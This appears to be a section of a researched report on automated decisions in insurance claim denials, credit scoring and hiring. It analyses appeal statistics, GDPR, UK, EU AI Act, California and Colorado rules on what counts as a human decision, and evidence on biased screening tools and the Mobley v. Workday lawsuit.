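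At two minutes per claim, a real review of 300,000 claims would also have taken 10,000 hours instead of 100, or about 30 doctors working full time for two months. Muney defended PxDx on similar grounds, telling ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. His argument is reasonable if the list is nearly always right, which Cigna could have checked by having doctors fully review a random sample of the denials.

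The 2000 paper's argument therefore still holds, but it supports much weaker claims about a signature than institutions tend to make. On the ten-level scale, PxDx would nominally be at level 5, where the computer acts if a human approves. As former staff describe its use, it was close to level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the human.

### Why successful appeals leave most denials standing

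When sign-off never changes the outcome, an appeal may be the first time anyone reads the file, and the appeal may still fail. Cigna wrote that it rejected van Terheyden's first appeal because he had no previously documented vitamin D deficiency, which the test was meant to detect. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Insurers can point to high reversal rates as a sign that appeals correct mistakes. The best recent figures are in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), from the US health department's inspector general. They cover 19 companies with about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members in June 2024 (PALTmed, 2026). The companies denied 12 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients or their doctors appealed 18 percent of those denials, and the companies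 reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed.

For 10,000 requests, the numbers work out as follows.

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| Denied | 1,200 |
| Denied and appealed | 216 |
| Reversed on appeal | 205 |
| Denials left standing | 995 |

A reversal rate of 95 percent thus reverses only 17 percent of all denials. The general rule is

$$\text{share of denials reversed} = \text{appeal rate} \times \text{reversal rate}$$

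We want to know the share of *wrongful* denials that appeals correct, which depends on how many of the 984 unappealed denials were wrongful. In the next table, we count every reversal as the correction of a wrongful denial.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrongful denials nobody corrected | Share of wrongful denials corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 935 | 18% |
| 50% | 492 | 29% |
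| 10% | 98 | 68% |

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the first row too pessimistic. But very ill patients may be the least able to appeal, however strong their case. A reversal also doesn't prove that the denial was wrong when the insurer made it, since the appeal may include new documents. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may also reverse denials because losing before an independent reviewer would hurt their official quality ratings.

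Even with these explanations, the high reversal rate suggests that the initial denials were poor. DistilINFO reports that naviHealth handled about half of the requests and denied 14 percent of them, and that insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials on appeal. Patients who won their appeals still had to wait, and KFF puts the average delay after an initial denial at five to six days.

Appeals are rarer still for small bills. Cigna expected 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial, which would be 15,000 of the 300,000. Even if every appeal succeeded, 285,000 denials would stand. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, but Rogin, reporting for PBS, gave the same rate for 49 million insurance denials in 2021, so it may be the rate for insurance in general and not for nH Predict.

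The notice affects how many people appeal. When coverage of a nursing facility stay is ending, the patient gets a standard notice from the facility. As UnitedHealth Group describes the Medicare procedure, the insurer sends a detailed explanation only if the patient appeals, so patients have to decide whether to appeal before they know the reasons. Patients who win may later receive another notice. In *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, two senators asked the three largest insurers how many patients this happened to, and how soon.

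### Laws that require a clinician to deny

Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds, and PxDx denials carried doctors' signatures. A rule that specifies only who must sign can therefore still allow an automated denial. Newer rules vary in how early in the decision process they apply.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes furthest. Software that insurers use to review care must draw on the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, not only on data about groups. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history. A doctor who signed 50 denials without opening the files would break this rule, even though the denials came from a doctor.

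| Rule | Main requirement | Stage it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Individual data, and a clinician who considers the patient's history | Acquisition, analysis and decision selection |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director individually reviews each medical denial and uses independent judgement | Decision selection, and acquisition indirectly |
| Texas, SB 815 | An automated system may not make a denial, wholly or partly | Decision selection |
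| Nebraska, LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis of a medical denial | Decision selection |
| Medicare Advantage rules | A clinician reviews before a medical denial, and a prediction alone may not end a stay | Acquisition and decision selection |

Nebraska's test is the easiest to satisfy, since an insurer can argue that a signature is a second basis. The Medicare rules are useful because they require new information at the time of the decision, whereas a reviewer can sign denials in bulk without any. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use software to predict a length of stay, but had to reassess the patient's condition before ending coverage.

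None of these rules directly controls how coordinators choose review dates, how many minutes a physician gets, or what happens to the career of someone who rarely denies. According to the Senate subcommittee, a manager at CVS, another large insurer, implied that success in reducing "unnecessary" referrals to doctors would depend partly on how often the doctors then denied. CVS also estimated in 2022 that automating up to 174,000 approvals of hospital and facility stays would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. A law that lets software approve requests but reserves denials for clinicians doesn't remove this financial incentive to deny.

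Medicare's own experiment, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, creates a similar incentive by paying technology companies a share of the spending they prevent. The companies use AI to review prior authorisation requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. WISeR began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a limited set of services in traditional Medicare, where KFF notes that prior authorisation had been rare.

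WISeR's safeguard therefore applies only to decision selection, and only for refusals. The software may still gather the evidence, assess it and determine which requests a clinician sees, and the clinician works for or with a company that earns more when Medicare pays less. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, which is better than a single appeal but still depends as much on their persistence. To judge the first year, outsiders would need to know how many refused requests providers never resubmitted, how long clinicians spent on each refusal, and how often they approved a request the software had marked as failing the criteria.

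## How to determine which step the law treats as the decision

Many laws impose duties on an institution when a machine makes a decision about someone, but few or none when a machine only helps a person decide. An institution that says its staff decide every case is therefore making a legal claim as well as a factual one. A pipeline map can test the factual claim. The legal claim also depends on which step the relevant law treats as the decision, which differs between European, British and American law.

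### A credit score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

The leading ruling on where such a decision takes place is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some she considered incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but treated the factors behind the score and their weights as trade secrets. It also said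 it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be the decision.

On a pipeline map, SCHUFA performs information analysis and the lender performs decision selection. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, OQ would have no way to find out why her score was poor. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but SCHUFA would not have to provide it because it had made no decision, and the lender could not provide it because lenders generally don't have it. The court wanted to prevent this, and saw a risk that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22.

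The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court of Justice considered the word broad enough to include a credit score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Whether the score significantly affected people depended on how lenders used it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice therefore held that calculating a score is itself a decision when a lender draws strongly on the score.

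The court asked whether SCHUFA's own process was automated, so a bank employee who later reviews the score can't change the answer. The employee can affect only how strongly the bank relies on the score. The score stays outside Article 22 only if the bank's staff reach their own conclusions from other evidence often enough that a poor score doesn't determine the outcome.

The Court of Justice gave no figure for "strongly". A high refusal rate, like a low override rate, is weak evidence that banks relied on the score, because they might have refused most of the same people without it. The Court worked from the Wiesbaden court's findings and didn't need to consider this problem, but a credit agency could raise it in a later case.

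In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it has to give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. SCHUFA gave OQ a score and a rough outline of the method, which would probably not be enough today.

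In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automated decisions easier to justify but keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so courts would still have to determine which step is the decision.

Article 22 does little about filtering, because a decision is not solely automated if a reviewer carefully weighs everything on the screen, even if software filtered out the most important document.

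### Britain's new rules

In February 2026 Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant decisions by solely automated means in most circumstances, provided they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and Article 22D lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful.

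*What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance updated in March by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, sets out three questions: whether the system is making a decision about a person, whether that decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated. The ICO advises organisations to consider the questions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily look for human involvement at the wrong point.

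One of its examples is a hospital that uses software to sort incoming patients by urgency, based on their symptoms, medical history and demographic details. Predicting each patient's risk is profiling, and using the prediction to triage patients without meaningful human involvement is an automated decision, even though every patient may eventually see a doctor. The doctor gets involved only after the patient has waited, which is too late to make the triage a human decision. A nurse would have to review the urgency category before it determined the wait.

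The ICO treats a place in a queue as a possible decision, though the four-stage model would class it as information acquisition. It also says that a system doesn't need artificial intelligence or a complex algorithm to come under the rules, so software that applies a short list of fixed criteria can make an automated decision.

In another example, an insurer's software reads drivers' social media posts, labels the drivers "safe" or "unsafe", converts the label into a risk score and bases the premium on it. The ICO classes the score as profiling and the pricing as the decision, whereas the European court in SCHUFA was willing to call a score itself a decision. The difference may matter little when the same insurer produces the score and sets the premium. If one British company sold a score to another, a person in OQ's position would have a less certain case, because British courts don't have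 to follow a European ruling made after Brexit.

### The AI Act and profiling

The EU's AI Act bases its duties on a tool's intended purpose, before anyone has used the tool on a case. It lists high-risk uses, including assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, admitting students and triaging emergency patients. Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool for four kinds of task if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions.

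| Exempt task | Example from the Act's preamble | Where it falls in the stage model |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories | Information acquisition |
| Improving the result of work a person has finished | Polishing the language of a draft | After the person's decision |
| Detecting departures from earlier decision patterns | Checking whether a teacher graded unusually | Information analysis, after the person's decision |
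| A preparatory task for an assessment | Indexing files or translating documents | Information acquisition |

The exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people. A score that predicts how a particular person will behave is profiling, so in a listed use it stays high-risk even if reviewers read every file and often disagree with it. For tools that don't profile, the European Commission must provide guidelines with practical examples of what is and isn't high-risk.

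Institutions have some time to prepare. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The exemption assumes that early tasks are minor, which isn't always true. If a tool that summarises asylum interviews leaves out an applicant's second arrest, it can affect the outcome more than a risk score would, even though the tool may look preparatory and doesn't necessarily profile anyone. A provider relying on the exemption should have to show how often its summaries omit facts that matter.

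The Act also doesn't cover software that only executes rules written by people, because its definition of AI excludes such software. So it probably wouldn't cover Cigna's list of accepted codes or Michigan's rule about discrepancies in claimants' records.

### California and Colorado

California's regulations on automated decisions and Colorado's new law both take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls their thresholds "vastly different".

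| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses above certain sizes, such as about $28 million in annual revenue | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits |
| Role of the machine | Substantially replaces human decision-making | Materially influences the decision |
| Areas both cover | Lending, housing, education, employment, healthcare | The same |
| Additional areas | None | Insurance, essential government services and public benefits |
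| Outcomes | Providing or denying a service | Access, eligibility, selection, pay, and some prices and terms |

California's rules cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A system with such a reviewer falls outside the rules even if the reviewer never disagrees with the output. The rules therefore apply to decision selection and largely do not cover how software shaped the choice beforehand.

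The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers earlier stages of the pipeline. Under the law, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Ways of influencing a decision include "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", which together cover the first three stages. After an adverse decision, people can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request human review where commercially reasonable.

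Colorado's bill requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence, have training and authority, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to it. California's test has no equivalent of the last requirement. But the Colorado review is a right people have after a decision, and offering it doesn't remove the system from the law's scope.

Colorado's exclusions leave some gaps. The law doesn't cover tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review, so it could fail to cover a tool that produces an incomplete summary. It also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. A law written this way probably wouldn't cover a fraud model like DWP's, although choosing which claims to check can delay people's payments.

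A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the challenge was pending in May. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January as the deadline for detailed rules.

The main dispute over those rules is what "materially influence" means. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards. Under the first, an output is exempt only if its effect is trifling. Under the second, it can be exempt if it wasn't a substantial factor and other information played a significantly larger role. Suppose a landlord weights references at 80 percent and a tenant score at 20 percent. The law would cover the score under the first standard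 but might not under the second.

Both standards presume that an output about a person influenced the final decision if the two are consistent and the decision-maker either saw the output or received information screened using it. The screening condition is unusual because it covers filtering, which the other laws mostly leave out. Under the second standard, the landlord in the example could rebut the presumption by showing that a knowledgeable employee with authority to decide had independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the result.

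Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state's October draft adopted the second standard. The draft also kept the presumption, which Crenshaw argues confuses correlation with causation. The objection is fair because an accurate reviewer and an accurate tool will usually agree even if neither influences the other. Yet if the reviewer had seen the tool's output, the presumption would apply to every case on which they agreed.

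But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. Unlike a rejected tenant, the company has the logs and knows how its reviewers work. It can also easily create good evidence by having reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the output. The first standard listed this as a way to rebut the presumption, and Crenshaw reports that the October draft accepts independent review and other evidence from the time of the decision.

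The state also wants companies to tell people what the machine did. A sample notice to a student in the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes the words "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". That would be true whether the reviewer read the bank statements or approved fifty awards at once. A better notice would state what the reviewer looked at and whether they could have awarded more.

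### One triage tool under five sets of rules

Suppose a for-profit college, large enough for California's regulations to apply, recruits students in all of these places. It has 5,000 applicants for 1,000 seats. Software predicts each applicant's chance of finishing the degree and sorts the applications into three groups.

The software immediately offers places to the 600 applicants with the highest scores. Officers read the next 1,400 applications in full, with the score visible, and make 400 offers. The other 3,000 applications wait at the back of the queue in case places are left, but none are. Those applicants get a letter, signed by the admissions director, saying that the course is full. The college calls the software a triage tool and says it never rejects anyone.

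The college, its numbers and the readings of the law below are illustrative, and a court could disagree with some of them.

| | 600 automatic offers | 1,000 refusals after a full reading | 3,000 refusals without a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decision | Outside, unless officers draw strongly on the score | Very probably an automated decision |
| UK, Article 22A | Automated decision | Outside, if the officers' involvement is meaningful | Very probably an automated decision |
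| EU AI Act | High-risk tool | High-risk tool | High-risk tool |
| California | Covered | Outside, if officers meet the three-part test | Probably covered |
| Colorado | Covered, but no adverse outcome to explain | Presumed covered where the refusal matches the score | Covered |

The laws differ most in how they treat the middle group. If the officers do their work well, three of the five sets of rules do not cover those refusals. In Colorado, the college may have to prove that its officers worked independently. Under the AI Act, the officers' work does not affect the classification.

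Nobody looked at these 3,000 applications, so the signature is unlikely to count as involvement under any of these laws. The college's best argument is that the director refused them because the course was full, but it was full for these applicants and not others because of where the software had put them. The ICO's hospital example supports this reading, since the patients there are also only waiting.

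Even when a law covers an automated decision, people don't always get every right it provides. California normally requires businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human. A college doesn't have to offer either option if it uses an automated tool only to assess applicants' ability for admission, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

Now suppose the college drops the prediction and has its software refuse everyone with a grade average below 2.5. The AI Act probably no longer applies, because people wrote the rule and the software only executes it. The European and British data protection rules still apply, because they cover refusals made without human involvement, whether or not the software uses AI.

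Colorado has not settled how to treat such cut-offs. In an example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a tool finds that a homebuyer's income exceeds a grant programme's $75,000 limit, and the notice must disclose this as an automatic reason for denial. Crenshaw wants the final rules to exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria, because they exercise no discretion. That is true of such tools, including Robodebt, which applied a fixed formula, but the people who chose the grant's cut-off did exercise discretion, and they never saw the applicant.

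### The argument over a broad reading

People who favour a broad reading of "decision" are mainly worried about token review. If a signature is enough to avoid the law, an institution can avoid it by having staff spend a few seconds on each case. The privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer groups asked Colorado in October for stronger rules.

Businesses object that a broad reading covers too much ordinary work. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, wants Colorado to raise its threshold and cites California's, which is much higher. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, says the state's definitions are broader than the GDPR's. The wording is broader, but the SCHUFA ruling narrowed the difference for scores that a lender draws on strongly.

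Crenshaw adds that companies have less reason to employ reviewers if review doesn't reduce their legal duties. This is a drawback of Colorado's approach, but California's approach rewards companies for having a reviewer who meets the test on paper, so somebody has to check what the reviewer does in practice.

The objection is strongest for companies that only supply scores. Suppose a credit agency sells the same score to two banks. One refuses everyone below 500, and the other treats the score as one item among many. Under SCHUFA, the agency makes a decision about the first bank's applicants and perhaps not about the second's, although it did the same thing for both. Its legal position depends on how each bank uses the score, which it may not know and can't control. It could require banks to report this, but a small agency may not be able to insist.

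Disclosure also burdens suppliers. According to Crenshaw, Colorado's October draft would require companies to give people their final scores on request, which could help fraudsters work out how a model operates. Companies would also have to name every data source, and in some cases list within 15 days every third party that holds relevant data.

These concerns justify limits on what a supplier must reveal, but they don't solve OQ's problem. She needed to know why her score was poor, and only SCHUFA could tell her. Colorado's law handles this more neatly than the SCHUFA ruling did, because nobody has to decide whether the supplier or the customer made the decision. The company that uses the score must explain the score's role to the person, and the developer must give that company the information it needs. The developer has this duty only if it marketed, configured or sold the tool for such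 decisions. It may withhold trade secrets, but it must say that it has.

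## Worked example: automation at each stage of hiring

Employers tend to put cheap automated steps first and expensive human ones last, so software can remove most applicants before anyone reads their applications. Suppose a company advertises one graduate analyst job and 1,000 people apply. The company and its numbers are invented, but employers described most of the steps to Britain's ICO.

### From advert to rejection letter

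Some people never get the chance to apply for a job because they never see the advert. The company picks an audience, and the advertising platform's software then picks who in that audience sees the advert, usually by predicting who will respond. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) by buying job adverts on Facebook and aiming them at the same broad audience. Adverts for lumber jobs reached people who were about 90 percent male, while adverts for supermarket cashiers reached people who were about 85 percent female. A recruiter who sees only the number of clicks and applications won't notice this skew.

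At intake, employers often ask yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and software rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. In the example, it rejects 120 people. Most are ineligible, but a few probably misread the question. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, this isn't a decision in the legal sense, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anybody. That is hard to reconcile with the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions, which doesn't require AI or a complex algorithm. On a pipeline map, the step is full automation of decision selection, under a rule that someone at the company wrote.

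Software then parses each CV into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. No applicants are rejected at this step, but if the parser misreads a two-column page and drops a job, the parsed CV will have an unexplained gap, and the next piece of software will score that version.

The company scores the remaining 880 CVs against the job description, which is information analysis, and invites the top 200 to an online test, which is decision selection. Nobody opens the other 680. Employers commonly automate each of these stages. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80 percent of US employers used AI tools in hiring. In a British survey of 1,000 recruitment professionals, which the ICO cites in its chapter on *Meaningful human involvement*, 37 percent automated rejections entirely.

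Of the 200 people invited to take the test, 50 never finish it. Software scores the test and a recorded interview for the other 150, and 110 fall below the cut-off. The ICO saw tools that score behaviour games, interview transcripts and the tone of an applicant's speech, but none that processed biometric data to detect emotions.

A recruiter now reads the remaining 40 applications and picks eight. The hiring manager interviews those eight and makes one offer, which the candidate accepts.

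| Step | People entering | People leaving | Who has read their applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill questions | 1,000 | 120 | Nobody |
| CV score | 880 | 680 | Nobody |
| Test and recorded interview | 200 | 160 | Nobody |
| Shortlist | 40 | 32 | The recruiter |
| Interview with the manager | 8 | 7 | The recruiter and the manager |

Of the 999 people who don't get the job, 960 (96 percent) leave the process before anyone reads their application. The recruiter can still truthfully say she chose the shortlist herself. If she read the top 200 CVs before sending out the test, 800 people (80 percent) would still leave with their applications unread.

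Finally, software sends the rejections, and their timing can mislead applicants about why they were rejected. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, advises employers to stop inviting candidates to further stages after rejecting them. Such a candidate would blame a bad interview for a rejection that was already decided on the basis of the CV score.

### How small gaps multiply

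Suppose 500 applicants belong to group A and 500 to group B. At each of the three automated steps, group B's pass rate is 0.85 times group A's.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio at this step | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 500 | 500 | | |
| Passed the kill questions | 476 | 404 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Invited to the test | 116 | 84 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Reached the recruiter | 25 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

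(The numbers of people are rounded, so dividing them gives slightly different ratios.)

A group's overall pass rate is the product of its pass rates at each step, so the ratios multiply too:

$$0.85 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.61$$

The usual American test is the four-fifths guideline, from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. A group's pass rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the most successful group's. Each step here meets that threshold on its own, but any two combined fall below it. To keep the overall ratio above 0.8, three equal steps would each need a ratio of at least 0.929, and six would each need at least 0.964.

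If the recruiter treats the last 40 people identically, she will on average shortlist five from group A and three from group B.

The Guidelines tell employers to look at the whole process first, so an employer who followed them would find the 0.61. But in practice, one vendor may supply the CV score and another the test, and each can truthfully report 0.85. The employer can't safely multiply the vendors' published ratios instead of following the applicants through the process, because a vendor's figure may come from a different pool of people. For example, if the test measures much the same thing as the CV score, most of the people who would have failed the test will already have been rejected at the CV stage, and the gap at the test may be smaller than the vendor's figure suggests.

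One vacancy also provides too little data to prove much. Even if both groups had the same prospects, a difference as large as 25 against 15 would arise by chance about one time in ten. A difference of 250 against 150 across ten similar vacancies would very rarely arise by chance.

In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the main federal employment discrimination law. But the Guidelines remain in the federal regulations, as the law firm Jackson Lewis points out. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still lose a private lawsuit over unequal outcomes. Federal enforcement has changed, however, and Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* warns that employers may be tempted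 to cut back on four-fifths calculations. Whatever the law requires, these calculations are still the easiest way to discover that several tolerable steps add up to a bad process.

### Why employers thought people were deciding

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers told the ICO how they automate recruitment. The ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026) that many were likely making solely automated decisions. Most had thought their tools only supported decisions.

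The employers weren't being unreasonable, since they required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. A person therefore assessed every successful candidate. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers judged their process by the applications that managers read, which were mostly the successful ones.

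The ICO illustrates this with a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone and can open anyone's answers, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. Green and red candidates therefore need separate stage profiles, although the job and the software are the same.

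Some managers and psychologists also help configure the tools, for example by choosing how much weight to give adaptability. The ICO does not count this as human involvement in the resulting decisions, because it happens long before anyone applies.

The employers in the study volunteered, and those who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than average, so the problem may be worse elsewhere. The ICO did not audit them, and the study gives no figure for "many". It also looked at processes rather than outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the unread candidates were suitable.

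Employers can now either review every candidate properly or accept that they make automated decisions and provide the legal safeguards. Spending three minutes on each of the 880 CVs in the example would take 44 hours. DLA Piper, a law firm, expects many employers with large volumes of applications to choose the safeguards. Few can have provided these properly while they believed they were making no automated decisions. The regulator also wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making such decisions, and they have committed to acting on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

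The right to contest an automated decision works best when applicants know the criteria. In an example from the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, an employer uses software that is 99.9 percent accurate to remove applicants who don't meet the minimum requirements. With 20,000 applicants, the ICO expects it to remove about 20 suitable people, though the true number may be lower because the 20 errors could include unsuitable people who were kept. Suitable people who are removed can see that they meet the requirements and complain, but someone a tool ranked 450th out of 880 has no comparable way of knowing that the ranking was wrong.

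### What experiments show about recruiters and software

A recruiter who does read an application may still follow the software. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) by asking 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI. The AI favoured candidates of particular races to varying degrees. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and signalled race through names and membership of affinity groups.

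Without AI or with unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90 percent of the time. Some followed it even though they thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant. When participants took a test of unconscious associations before screening, they selected candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job 13 percent more often, a much smaller effect than that of the AI.

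The participants were screening fictional people and had nothing at stake, so professional recruiters might resist biased scores more. But recruiters also have less time per CV, which could make them resist less. Either way, after this experiment it is unsafe to assume that the recruiter who reads the last 40 applications will correct a bias in the scores shown beside them.

The best result in favour of automation comes from having software conduct the interview and people make the decision. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision based on that evaluation and a standardised test.

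| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Change with AI interviews |
|---|---|
| Received a job offer | +12% |
| Started the job | +18% |
| Still employed after 30 days | +17% |

Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. The last two rows imply that people interviewed by the AI were about as likely to stay for a month once they started as those interviewed by humans, so the extra hires don't seem to have been worse. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly, and 78 percent of those who had a choice picked the AI. The transcripts suggest that the AI did better because it got applicants to reveal more information relevant to the job.

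In the four-stage model, the firm automated part of information acquisition and kept people at decision selection. For the graduate analyst vacancy, by contrast, software scores the recorded interviews and removes 110 people without a recruiter hearing their answers. Jabarian and Henkel's results therefore support AI interviewers, but they aren't evidence for that cut-off, and they may not apply to senior jobs.

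The evidence on ranking CVs is less favourable and varies with the design of the software. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used three language models to match CVs to job descriptions, changing only the names on the CVs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1 percent of cases and names associated with women in 11.1 percent.

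*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports a different bias, in which language models preferred CVs they had written. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. A four-fifths calculation by race or sex could miss this bias entirely. Employers have since moved to newer models, which may be more or less biased, so these figures justify testing the current tool but don't estimate its bias.

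A screening algorithm can lower or raise the share of Black and Hispanic candidates chosen for interviews, depending on its design. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) used a large American company's recruitment records to compare the company's own screening with two algorithms. An ordinary algorithm, which learned from past hiring, picked interview candidates who were more likely to be hired than the company's picks, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. A second algorithm gave extra credit to candidates whose quality was uncertain, so that the company would learn about kinds of people it had rarely interviewed. Its picks were also more likely to be hired than the company's, and more of them were Black or Hispanic.

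Human screening is a low standard for automation to meet. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large American companies for their study *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Some of those companies may have used screening software, but people preferred some names over others long before such software existed.

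### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

American discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday wasn't hiring Mobley, so he argues that it acted as the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, and let the case continue in July 2024. Under this theory, the plaintiffs don't have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate, only that its tools disadvantaged a protected group without a good enough reason (an unjustified "disparate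 impact").

The theory depends on which stage the software automated. Employers delegated very little if it only organised applications, but they delegated decision selection if it removed applicants from consideration. Workday maintains that its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim as a group. In June 2026, according to Claims Journal, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law, including by people who live and applied elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history. The plaintiffs then asked for class status on a wider set of claims, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in September in *Black Job Seekers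 Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

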